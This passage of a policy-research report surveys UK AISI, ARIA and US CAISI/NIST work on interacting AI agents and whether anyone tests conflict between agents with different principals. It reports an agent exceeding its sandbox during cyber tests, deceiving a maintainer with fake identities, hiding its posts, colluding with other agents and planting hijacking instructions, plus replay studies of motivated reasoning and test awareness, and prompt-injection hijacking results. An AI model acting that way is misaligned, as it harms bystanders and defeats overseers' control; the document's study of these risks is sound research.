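The strand of the agenda about escaping restrictions has grown the most of the three, mainly into research on whether monitors can catch a single misbehaving agent. In October 2025 the institute released ControlArena, a software library for experiments on controlling AI systems. In December 2025 it published a test of monitors that look for sabotage by coding agents, and in July 2026 it described its attempts to defeat the monitors that leading AI companies use internally. By December 2026 it was calling "monitorability", or how well monitors can catch an AI system, a priority research area. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitorability includes working with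 other agents among the things that AI systems can now do, but it focuses on whether people can still tell what a system is doing.

The institute has also tested models' propensities, as a conflict evaluation would have to. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. Each test involved one agent and one employer. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, although two of the Claude models often declined to help with the research.

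The markets strand has produced less visible work. In spring 2026 the institute published *How are AI Agents used?*, a study of 177,000 agent tools, the pieces of software through which agents look things up and take actions. It aimed to find out what tasks agents perform, the kind of tracking the agenda had promised. A survey like this can suggest where agents with different principals are likely to meet. If thousands of tools let agents place orders, for example, buyers' agents and sellers' agents will presumably meet, but a count of tools can't show whether those agents complete a sale.

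UK AISI's interest in agent teams continues in its research on how to get the most out of a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing and covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the report finds that scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it work as an agent, remains an important source of progress.

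The Trends Report also shows why a conflict evaluation would fit awkwardly into the institute's routine. Its results mostly cover what models can do and how well their safeguards work. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings inform day-to-day dealings with AI companies and help them decide when a model is safe to deploy. That works well when the fault lies in one company's model. But if models from two companies keep reaching deadlock, the result concerns how the two interact, and each company could reasonably argue that the other's model should have given way.

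UK AISI's most recent statement of aims concentrates on what happens inside AI companies. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) argues that rapid progress has outpaced the methods for overseeing advanced systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute's staff want to help the industry agree on better practices, which is different from running tests. Conflict between principals is more likely to arise later, once different customers' agents start dealing with each other.

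None of this published work is a conflict evaluation. The institute may still have run one, since it doesn't publish everything it does. The agenda gives no details about dual-use science, which includes chemistry and biology, and it describes its lists of future research as samples. The lack of a published conflict evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the institute hasn't run one. It is slightly stronger evidence than it would be for chemistry, because publishing a chemical weapons test could help somebody make a weapon, while publishing that two shopping agents often fail to agree on a price would probably not endanger anyone. Tests of agents that negotiate for governments or armed forces might be more sensitive.

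### The incident of July 2026

UK AISI found its clearest evidence of agents acting against other parties by accident. In late July 2026, its staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. They ran seven models a total of 122 times, and each time the agent had to find a protected piece of data. The testers had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

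On 28 July the security team noticed data leaving the institute through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour and then found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs.

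In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the investigators found no evidence of real-world harm.

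Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Some of the instructions contained a mistake that made the challenge look impossible to solve by legitimate means, which may have led the agent to use illegitimate ones. But that can't fully explain its behaviour, because it did the same in some runs where it had everything it needed. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. At the start of October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and could resume most of its testing.

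Agents interacted in two ways during the incident. First, agents that the institute was testing separately cooperated. One left public messages on GitHub, the website where the project was hosted, offering to work with any other agents given the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and reused them. This was collusion, since the testers hadn't wanted the agents to help each other. (OpenAI's agents did something similar on a larger scale that month, when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.) The agents in the institute's tests colluded in public, whereas the agenda had warned about secret codes and silent guesswork.

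The second kind of interaction involved agents with different principals. Mythos 5 planted instructions meant to hijack other people's AI coding assistants, which work for their own users, and make them run harmful code. Mythos 5 was trying to take control of the assistants, and the agents had nothing to negotiate about.

### Replaying the attack

One possible excuse for the attack is that Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise, since it had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the attack with altered information.

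A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the software around it periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. Then they let the model carry on for up to 50 turns. This time a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions, so the model couldn't harm anybody. In separate runs, they stopped and asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

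After about four additions to the evidence, most of Mythos 5's answers described an attack as out of bounds and harmful to a real person. But it still went on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that attacking would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, possibly in part because it suspected it was being tested. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out because it was too aware of being in a simulation.

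The models often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was fictional. One was that the project contained a file called CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 often inferred from this file that the maintainer was itself an AI agent, although human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training models to complete tasks encourages it, though they have no direct evidence about the training.

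They wrote 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the problem went beyond one incident. Each scenario had a permitted target and some outsiders whom the model should have left alone. The next table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The last column gives the main kind of reason the model wrote down for not going through with an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
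|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 scored zero mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack more often if an attack were easier. GPT-6 Astra's zero is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't say how much of the improvement comes from better values and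 how much from the models being better at guessing when they are being tested.

Their results come only from cybersecurity challenges and depend heavily on what models write about their own reasoning. But the gap between what models said and what they did matters for anyone testing for conflict. Mythos 5's answers about how it would behave and what it considered acceptable were a poor guide to what it did in the middle of a difficult task. A conflict evaluation should therefore have the agents actually negotiate, even though it would be easier to ask them whether they would accept a fair split or whether they think threats are acceptable. The negotiation should preferably last long enough that the agents have something invested in the result.

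The researchers also recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has called the situation a simulation. The same advice would apply to an agent that wrecks a negotiation and says it was only a game.

### Why harm to a bystander is not conflict

The July incident had some features of conflict. An agent working for one party pursued its goal at the expense of another. Its attack on the project was pure waste, because the agent gained nothing and several people had to spend time fending it off.

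But the interaction was not a mixed-motive one, because the maintainer had no use for anything Mythos 5 could offer and hadn't chosen to deal with it. Everybody ended up worse off, but that can happen without a failed negotiation, as when a burglar breaks a window and runs away empty-handed. The maintainer was also human. Even if Mythos 5 had been right that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the testers, that agent would have been part of the puzzle, with no principal of its own to represent.

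The remedies differ too. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits it has been given. An agent that met this standard would have left the maintainer alone, but two agents that met it could still end up in conflict, as in the quarrel over computer time.

UK AISI could build a conflict evaluation from much the same material. Suppose one agent works for a company that needs a fault in the open-source project fixed, and a second agent reviews contributions for the maintainer. Both sides gain from a good repair, but the company wants it accepted this week, while the maintainer wants the company to pay for a month of testing first. The testers could give each side a score, run the negotiation a few hundred times with different pairs of models, and record how often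 the agents abandon a repair that both principals wanted and how much each principal loses as a result.

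## Cooperation and competition between agents in UK public research funding

UK AISI has paid university researchers to study how AI agents cooperate and compete, though its own staff have published no evaluations of conflict between agents. It first funded this work through a grant programme launched in October 2024, seven months before it published its research agenda. Since then, another British agency has committed much larger sums to research on agents that act for different people.

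### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

The government announced these grants at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. It set aside £8.5 million, including £4 million for a first phase of about 20 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. UK AISI ran the programme with two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK.

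The AI Security Institute used "systemic" safety to mean the effects of AI on society once people use it, beyond what an individual model can do. Its staff wanted to know what might go wrong in schools, hospitals and banks, and how models acting as agents might interact "in the wild". They were most interested in the next two to five years, when they expected models to start acting on users' behalf and to interact with other models more often.

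The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses the example of AI-generated misinformation to show which approaches were eligible for funding. Training a model to make fewer factual errors was "model-focused" work, which the programme wouldn't pay for. Helping people to trust legitimate content, even when AI output is often unreliable, was "systems-focused" and could get a grant.

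This rule suits research on conflict in one way, because two agents can waste the resource they are fighting over without either being faulty. But it also excludes some remedies. In the dispute over computer time, a project to train agents to suggest a coin toss would presumably have been model-focused and so ineligible, but a booking system that tossed the coin for them would have been eligible.

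One of the suggested topics, infrastructure for AI agents, includes interactions between agents. The staff wrote that risks could arise between a person and an agent, between an agent and the world, "between two AI agents", or from a whole ecosystem of agents. They labelled risks between two agents "cooperative AI", the name of a research field that studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people.

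They suggested four questions on this topic:

- which threats from agents nobody can deal with before a model's release;
- how to give agents identifiers, monitor them in real time and log their activity;
- how a model's awareness of its situation, or its ability to modify itself, would affect its dealings with other agents;
- how to test theoretical work on AI collusion in different sectors of society.

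To study collusion, a team might check whether agents that set electricity prices in a simulated market ever meet a mathematical definition of it. Collusion also appears in the suggestions for finance, where the staff worried that AI agents could worsen price-fixing and insider trading "potentially even without human intent". They proposed simulating such failures and monitoring markets in real time. The concern about markets appears again in the May 2025 research agenda.

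The list of suggested problems doesn't mention conflict or bargaining, but "cooperative AI" was broad enough to cover both, and the staff invited applicants to propose other problems.

### Three awards out of twenty

There were more than 300 grant applications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Over 150 outside reviewers cut them to 82, which were then assessed by a panel chaired by Siân John of the security company NCC Group. The institute selected the final 20 projects and gave each up to £200,000. Because it could choose only from proposals that other people had written and shortlisted, the selection is an imperfect guide to its priorities.

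Three awards dealt with cooperation or competition between agents. Together they were worth at most £600,000, or 15% of the first phase's funding. Most of the money went to other subjects, such as AI in hospitals, misinformation during emergencies and training for people who operate ships remotely.

Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen at the University of Edinburgh won one of these awards to understand and improve how AI agents behave in competitive and cooperative games. UK AISI wanted research on games to show how "competition or collusion might emerge without designer intent". A project like this can reveal more about conflict if it includes games in which both players would gain by holding back, because neither competition nor collusion is itself conflict.

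Syed Zaidi and two colleagues at the University of Leeds won an award to study strategic decisions and cooperation among agents in telecommunications, with safety and governance in mind. Agents in telecoms can come into conflict in many ways. Suppose two phone companies have transmitters on opposite sides of a street, and each company's agent controls its transmitter's power. Turning up the power improves the signal for that company's customers but interferes with the other company's signal. If both agents turn it up, the interference cancels out the benefit and both companies pay for more electricity. If one company owned both transmitters, the same waste would be miscoordination, and the company could fix it by changing its own software.

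UK AISI's summary of the portfolio lists telecoms agents under the security of AI infrastructure, next to agents that control a computer's operating system, and puts research on how agents interact under a separate heading. The Leeds project could have fitted under either heading, so readers who rely on a government's own categories can miss relevant work.

The third award went to Yali Du at King's College London. According to the university's *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition* (2025), Du planned to have common generative models interact and see whether cooperative or exploitative behaviour emerged. The results would contribute to a "safety benchmark" for how AI systems interact. The team hoped to add human decision-makers later.

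Du gave the example of two driverless cars turning into the same road from opposite sides. If both are too accommodating, each waits for the other and they hold up the traffic. If both prioritise only getting their passengers home quickly, they crash. The crash is conflict, but the standoff is closer to miscoordination, because each car's goals allow the other to go first. A benchmark that rewarded only giving way would therefore give the standoff its highest score. Du wanted to collect data on how likely each outcome is. A conflict evaluation needs that data and an estimate of how bad each outcome would be.

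### From the King's grant to an experiment

The King's award probably paid for one of the experiments described earlier, in which selfish strategies took over large groups of agents. STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025), from the doctoral training centre where Willis studied, announced that Willis would join Du's project in June 2025. Willis is the first author of the paper on that experiment, and Du is the last. Willis and colleagues thank EPSRC for a grant without naming its programme, but the people, subject and funding body match those of the King's award.

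If so, UK AISI has paid for a conflict evaluation, because the experiment meets all four conditions for one.

The team began this line of research before the award. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, January 2025), which other public grants funded, they asked language models to write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and simulated how the strategies spread. The later experiment extended the method from pairs of players to large groups.

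Part of it resembles the benchmark that Du had promised. For each model, the team mixed selfish and group-minded strategies in different proportions and recorded how the group fared. They suggest that developers run this test before releasing a model. Ideally, the group would do well when most of the strategies are group-minded, and its results would decline gradually as the selfish share grows.

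No model did best in every game. When agents paid into a common fund, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well even in groups made up entirely of its selfish strategies, while GPT-5.4 Mini's groups came close to the worst possible result once selfish strategies were in the majority. But when 64 agents harvested a shared resource, groups made up entirely of Gemini's group-minded strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare. A benchmark's ranking of the models would have depended on which game it used.

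The software is open source and accepts new models and games, so UK AISI's testers could run it on an unreleased model without help from King's. It isn't clear whether they have. The test is cheap to run, but because its agents can't talk, it can't show whether two agents that disagree would negotiate, make threats or walk away.

### Game theory in the Alignment Project

UK AISI's next programme, the Alignment Project, was bigger and had a different purpose. Launched in July 2025, it funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. It began with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities, and new partners raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project announced 60 awards in February 2026, chosen from more than 800 applications.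 Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

One of the project's research areas is game theory. The AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* refers applicants to the taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues for a broader list of multi-agent risks, but most of its own questions concern the relationship between a person and the AI system that works for them.

One question is how to reward an agent when nobody knows everything it could do. The economist Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that a principal in this position does best to offer the agent a fixed share of what it produces. His proof assumes that the agent cannot severely harm the principal, and UK AISI asked for research on what happens without that assumption. A good answer would help make an agent loyal to its own principal but would do little about conflict between principals.

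The project comes closer to conflict in its questions about open-source game theory, which studies players that can read each other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave a well-known example in 2004, in which two agents play a prisoner's dilemma once. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Normally both would betray and get 1 point each.

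Now suppose each principal submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts. One possible program cooperates if the other is an exact copy of itself and betrays otherwise. If both principals submit this program, both get 3. A principal that switches to any other program is betrayed and gets at most 1. Neither has a reason to switch, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium even though the agents never meet again.

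This would be very useful for preventing conflict. UK AISI was interested mainly because it could also help an AI monitor collude with the model it watches, if the two can inspect each other's code or reasoning. Its staff asked how visible agents should be to one another to "encourage cooperation or discourage collusion". Those two aims may well conflict.

The staff also asked about commitments. Game theorists often consider only strategies without empty threats, which are threats a player would not carry out when the time came. The staff suspected that this restriction, called subgame perfection, was too narrow for AI systems that can credibly show they have bound themselves to act. Suppose a buyer's agent can prove it will walk away from any price above £8,500. The seller's agent may give in, but if it has made a similar commitment to accept nothing below £9,000, the sale is lost. Whatever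 the institute's reason for funding it, research on this question could explain when commitments prevent conflict and when they cause it.

None of the three projects that UK AISI highlighted when it announced the awards is about conflict between agents. The closest is by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information affect people's incentives. They and their colleagues are applying this work to the control of AI systems. Part of their project is about "memory design", which means choosing what an AI system remembers and what it forgets. This could matter in a negotiation, because an agent can't reveal the lowest price its principal would accept if it doesn't remember it. But the project's stated aim is to balance an AI system's capability against its safety.

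Several other awards fund work on related subjects. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes one project on how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system and another on the data that agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects draw on fields including game theory, statistics and physics, but the mention of game theory alone doesn't show that they deal with conflict between agents.

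In February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) planned to open another funding round in the summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expects to run other academic grants.

### The $10 million call

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind and three partners offered researchers up to $10 million to study what happens when agents "built by different organizations" interact (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). The partners were the research charity Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body. Google's philanthropic arm also supported the funding offer. UK AISI isn't among the named funders.

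The call's research agenda, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is explicitly about multi-principal settings, which are beginning to emerge as different organisations' agents share the same digital infrastructure. The table shows the agenda's four research clusters and the question in each that is most relevant to conflict.

| Research cluster | What the funders want | Closest question to conflict |
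|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | Realistic, repeatable simulations of many agents | When results from a simulation apply to real use |
| The science of agent networks | Explanations of how groups of agents gain abilities, fail or become unstable | How each agent's tendency to cooperate or defect affects the group |
| Agent infrastructure | Stress tests of systems for identity, reputation and commitments | How agents can settle disputes, renegotiate or end an agreement |
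| Oversight and control | Ways to detect collusion, trace failures and intervene | Which rules and information promote cooperation |

Conflict is not a named topic in any of the four clusters, while collusion has its own, but a team could study conflict under any of them. Research on dispute resolution would be especially relevant, because most of the games given to models end as soon as cooperation fails, whereas companies that dispute a contract can usually renegotiate. An agent that is bad at reaching agreements but good at repairing them might therefore do its principal little harm.

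The funders give sandboxes priority because results from the other clusters are hard to compare without realistic environments that other teams can reuse. They want advanced models to interact over long periods with tools, memory, limited money and ways to communicate, and they want researchers to work out when not to trust a simulation's results. These requirements are a sensible response to the objection that another prisoner's dilemma study will teach us little, but they make the experiments expensive. The funders suggest substituting smaller models trained to imitate the most advanced ones. The King's team kept its costs down by using fixed programs.

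The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offered grants of up to $300,000, or of between $300,000 and $1 million, for one or two years of work. The fund is large enough for ten grants of the maximum size. Applications closed on 8 August and decisions were due in the autumn, but the funders don't seem to have announced any awards by early December.

UK AISI's absence from the fund is only weak evidence that it lacks interest in the subject. It had just funded a large round of its own, with ARIA and Schmidt Sciences as partners. A government also has little reason to have two agencies join the same fund, and ARIA was the more obvious choice because it was already running a programme on agents that act for different people.

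### ARIA's Scaling Trust

ARIA funds research that could change what people think is possible and that it considers unlikely to happen otherwise. Its Scaling Trust programme funds research on how AI agents can coordinate securely on people's behalf. The budget is nearly £50 million, according to ARIA's *Scaling Trust*. That is about eighty times the most that the three systemic safety awards could have totalled.

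The programme aims to let agents make and enforce contracts with strangers without going through a bank, a court or a large platform. One part pays for open-source tools that help an agent record what its principal wants, negotiate, and check that the other side has done what it promised. Another pays for basic research, including mathematical guarantees of security. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects of up to 18 months. The first deadline was in March 2026, and ARIA has since accepted applications on a rolling basis.

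The programme spends public money on negotiation between agents, which UK AISI's agenda leaves out. However, better tools may not be enough. Secure contracts solve the problem of agents breaking agreements, but agents can still fail to agree on a contract, and GT-HarmBench's results in the game of Chicken suggest that contracts can make outcomes worse.

ARIA also plans an Arena, a physical site in Britain where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, and the best teams will compete for a prize fund of several million pounds. The Arena would be well suited to measuring conflict. The organisers could ask each team in advance for the worst price it would accept, keep the answers from the other teams, and count how often two teams fail to agree on a sale that would have benefited both.

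The competitions are meant to test secure coordination, but if the judges reward only security, a team could score well with an agent that nobody cheats because it rarely agrees to anything. Deducting points for each worthwhile trade an agent misses would discourage this, and the deductions would also show how much the agents lost through conflict.

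## Agent security and interoperability at the US centre

CAISI and its parent agency, NIST, have treated agents mainly as a computer security problem, whereas ARIA pays researchers to help agents make deals with strangers. Staff at CAISI and NIST want to know whether an agent's stated identity is real and whether an outsider can take control of the agent. They also want agents from different companies to work together, which will bring many more agents with different principals into contact.

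### What counts as a demonstrable risk

Two parts of CAISI's mandate could cover conflict between agents. The centre evaluates AI capabilities that might threaten national security, and NIST has it focus these evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also helps industry write voluntary standards, which need not concern those risks.

The words "such as" allow for other risks, but the main fear in all three named areas is that someone with a single capable model could do enormous damage. Conflict requires at least two agents, and the typical loss is a failed sale. Researchers can demonstrate such conflict in games, but few people would consider it a matter of national security.

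CAISI would have more reason to study agents that negotiate for armed forces. Its mandate also covers comparing American systems with those of adversaries, so it could have an American and a Chinese model negotiate and record how often they fail to reach a deal. Its published work on interacting agents has instead come from its other duties, on security and standards.

### Agent hijacking

CAISI's best-known tests of agents concern hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent reads. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the day's emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. The agent receives the request and the emails as one long text, so it may treat something it was only supposed to read as an order.

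In January 2025 the centre published tests of an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the staff used AgentDojo, a set of tools built at ETH Zurich that simulate office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Each test gave the agent a legitimate task and hid a malicious one in the data. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the malicious task.

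The staff added more dangerous malicious tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a suspicious link to everyone the user was due to meet. They often got the agent to do these things. They also wrote new attacks with UK AISI, aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best old one. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings.

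Repeating attacks also raised their average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% on one attempt to 80% when the staff tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have worked within 25 attempts, so some attacks must have kept failing. The staff recommended reporting results for each task separately, partly because a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email does much less damage than one that steals files.

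A later competition tested agents that ran on 13 leading models. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack the agents, and they succeeded at least once against every model. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the more capable models weren't always harder to hijack. Attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was less common. CAISI analysed the results with UK AISI, several AI companies and Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition.

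These hijacking tests don't measure conflict, because there is no deal that the attacker and the user could fail to reach. But hijacking matters for testing negotiation, because everything the other side writes is untrusted data. A buyer's agent has to consider a seller's arguments without obeying the seller's instructions. Training an agent to ignore outsiders might make it very secure but also almost impossible to bargain with.

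Some of CAISI's methods would also be useful in a conflict evaluation. A model that bargains well with familiar partners may do badly against an agent designed to exploit it, as Claude did against attacks designed for it. An average rate of failed deals would count a missed sale of stationery the same as a failed deal that leaves a hospital without oxygen.

### The request for information

In January 2026, CAISI asked directly about interacting agents in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). US agencies use these requests to formally collect outside advice, and anyone could reply to this one by 9 March.

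Three of the questions concern multiple agents. One is "What unique security threats, risks, or vulnerabilities currently affect multi-agent systems", as opposed to single agents. Another is whether security measures work differently in multi-agent systems. The third is about managing the risks of "interactions between AI agent systems and counterparties", and its list of possible counterparties ends with "other AI agent systems".

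"Counterparty" is the word in the request that most suggests conflict between agents, because it usually means the other side of a contract or trade. But the request also uses it for web servers, industrial machinery and login systems, which do not bargain. The nine questions that CAISI picked out for people who were short of time did not include any of the three questions.

The request covers three kinds of threat. Attackers may feed a model harmful data, somebody may have built a hidden weakness into the model, or a model that nobody has tampered with may still misbehave. Conflict between agents would fall under the third kind, if any. But CAISI limited that kind to threats to confidentiality, integrity and availability, the traditional concerns of computer security. Roughly, these mean that secrets stay secret, nobody improperly alters data, and people can use a system when they need it.

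The quarrel over computer time is arguably a failure of availability, because both companies can lose access to a working machine. A failed sale doesn't fit, because no secret gets out, the data is correct and every system is running. Respondents could have raised such cases under a question near the end of the request, which invites ideas from fields outside AI and cybersecurity.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents create new security threats and that these threats are slowing adoption. Respondents thought the basic principles of cybersecurity still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to publish practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

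According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), many large organisations asked NIST to extend its existing guidelines to agents rather than write a separate set. The paper also highlights an argument by the consultancy BCG that security now depends less on what a model can generate than on what a system has permission to do. This is a sensible way to think about a hijacked agent, but it's less useful for conflict between agents, since an agent that turns down a good offer is usually acting within its permissions.

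The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in to websites, came closer to addressing the multi-principal setting. It warned that many weaknesses come from poor ways of deciding whom to trust, such as improvised lists of approved systems, and that agents increasingly deal with several parties across different organisations. It proposed better identity systems, which NIST had already begun work on.

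### Interoperability and identity

On 17 February 2026, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to help businesses and the public adopt agents with confidence. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three "pillars". The first is support for industry-led standards and for American leadership in international standards bodies. The second is the development of open-source protocols, shared rules that let programs exchange messages. The third is research on agent security and identity.

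The third pillar of NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) includes research on identity and authentication "to enable secure human-agent and multi-agent interactions". The aim is for agents to know whom they are dealing with. None of the pillars covers how well a deal between two agents turns out for their principals.

Interoperability means that systems built by different companies can exchange information and use it. For example, a traveller's agent might ask a hotel's agent for a room on 4 May and get one for 5 April because the two write the day and month in different orders. A shared protocol prevents this kind of miscoordination, but it also makes it easy for agents with different principals to interact, which creates more opportunities for conflict. Agents that can make clear offers through a protocol can also use it to make clear threats.

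At the launch, NIST worried mainly that agents that couldn't work together would fragment the market and discourage people from using them. CAISI's early projects reflected this concern. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* reported that by May, CAISI was working on barriers to adopting agents in healthcare, finance and education.

Another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, handles the work on identity. The center builds example systems for businesses to copy. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The table explains the main terms with the example of an agent that places an order for a company.

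| Term | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Identification | Which agent is placing the order |
| Authentication | Whether it really is that agent and not an impostor |
| Authorisation | Whether it may place an order of this kind |
| Delegation | Which person or company it is acting for |
| Non-repudiation | Whether anyone can later deny that it placed the order |

Together these would let a supplier identify the agent's principal, which is necessary in any setting with more than one principal. However, Booth and colleagues planned to start with agents inside a single organisation, where they are easier to monitor and control. Their suggested uses were everyday office work, security analysis and software development. They left "external agents from untrusted sources" for possible later work, and these would include many of the agents a company might have to negotiate with.

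The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the abstract for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's authors. In an August post based on the responses, NIST warned that organisations rushing to use agents were repeating decades-old security mistakes. A second post, on the design of identity systems for agents, followed on 27 October. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments".

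### Security controls for teams of agents

NIST's plans for security controls include a clearer definition of a multi-agent system. A control is a safeguard, such as limiting who can read a file. NIST keeps a large catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, which many organisations already use. It is now preparing "overlays", which are selections from the catalogue adapted to a particular kind of technology. NIST doesn't require anyone to use the overlays.

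The plan includes five overlays, one of them for multi-agent systems. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes such a system as having "multiple agents working in concert taking action to operate cooperatively". This describes agents that share a goal rather than agents with opposing interests, such as a buyer's agent and a seller's agent.

An overlay for teams could still be valuable. If an attacker hijacks one agent, the others may trust its messages and spread the attack, so a company might want each agent to check where its instructions came from. The same safeguards could protect an agent that deals with outsiders, but they wouldn't make it better at reaching an agreement.

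NIST has made slow progress on the overlays. It proposed them in August 2025 and hoped to publish the first full draft early in the financial year that began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline of one overlay, for AI that makes predictions from past data. The main change in autumn 2026 was to the project's name, which now refers to "Super Intelligence". In early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still described the multi-agent overlay as a "proposed" use case and listed no draft of it.

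### Work since the renaming

CAISI's work has continued in the same direction since the centre was renamed in the autumn. The October incident guide from NIST, NSA and CISA is about agents that take significant actions without being told to and that break their operator's rules. It advises companies to restrict communication between agents "to prevent unauthorized coordination", which is a safeguard against collusion. A deadlock between two agents that follow their instructions wouldn't count as an incident.

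Other NIST projects cover similar subjects, but none is described as a test of conflict between agents. In early November, NIST announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 people about attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to limit the damage, with comments due by 18 December. CAISI is taking comments until February 2027 on how to evaluate "uplift", the extra ability that people get from using AI, according to NIST.

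### Why two secure agents can still fail to agree

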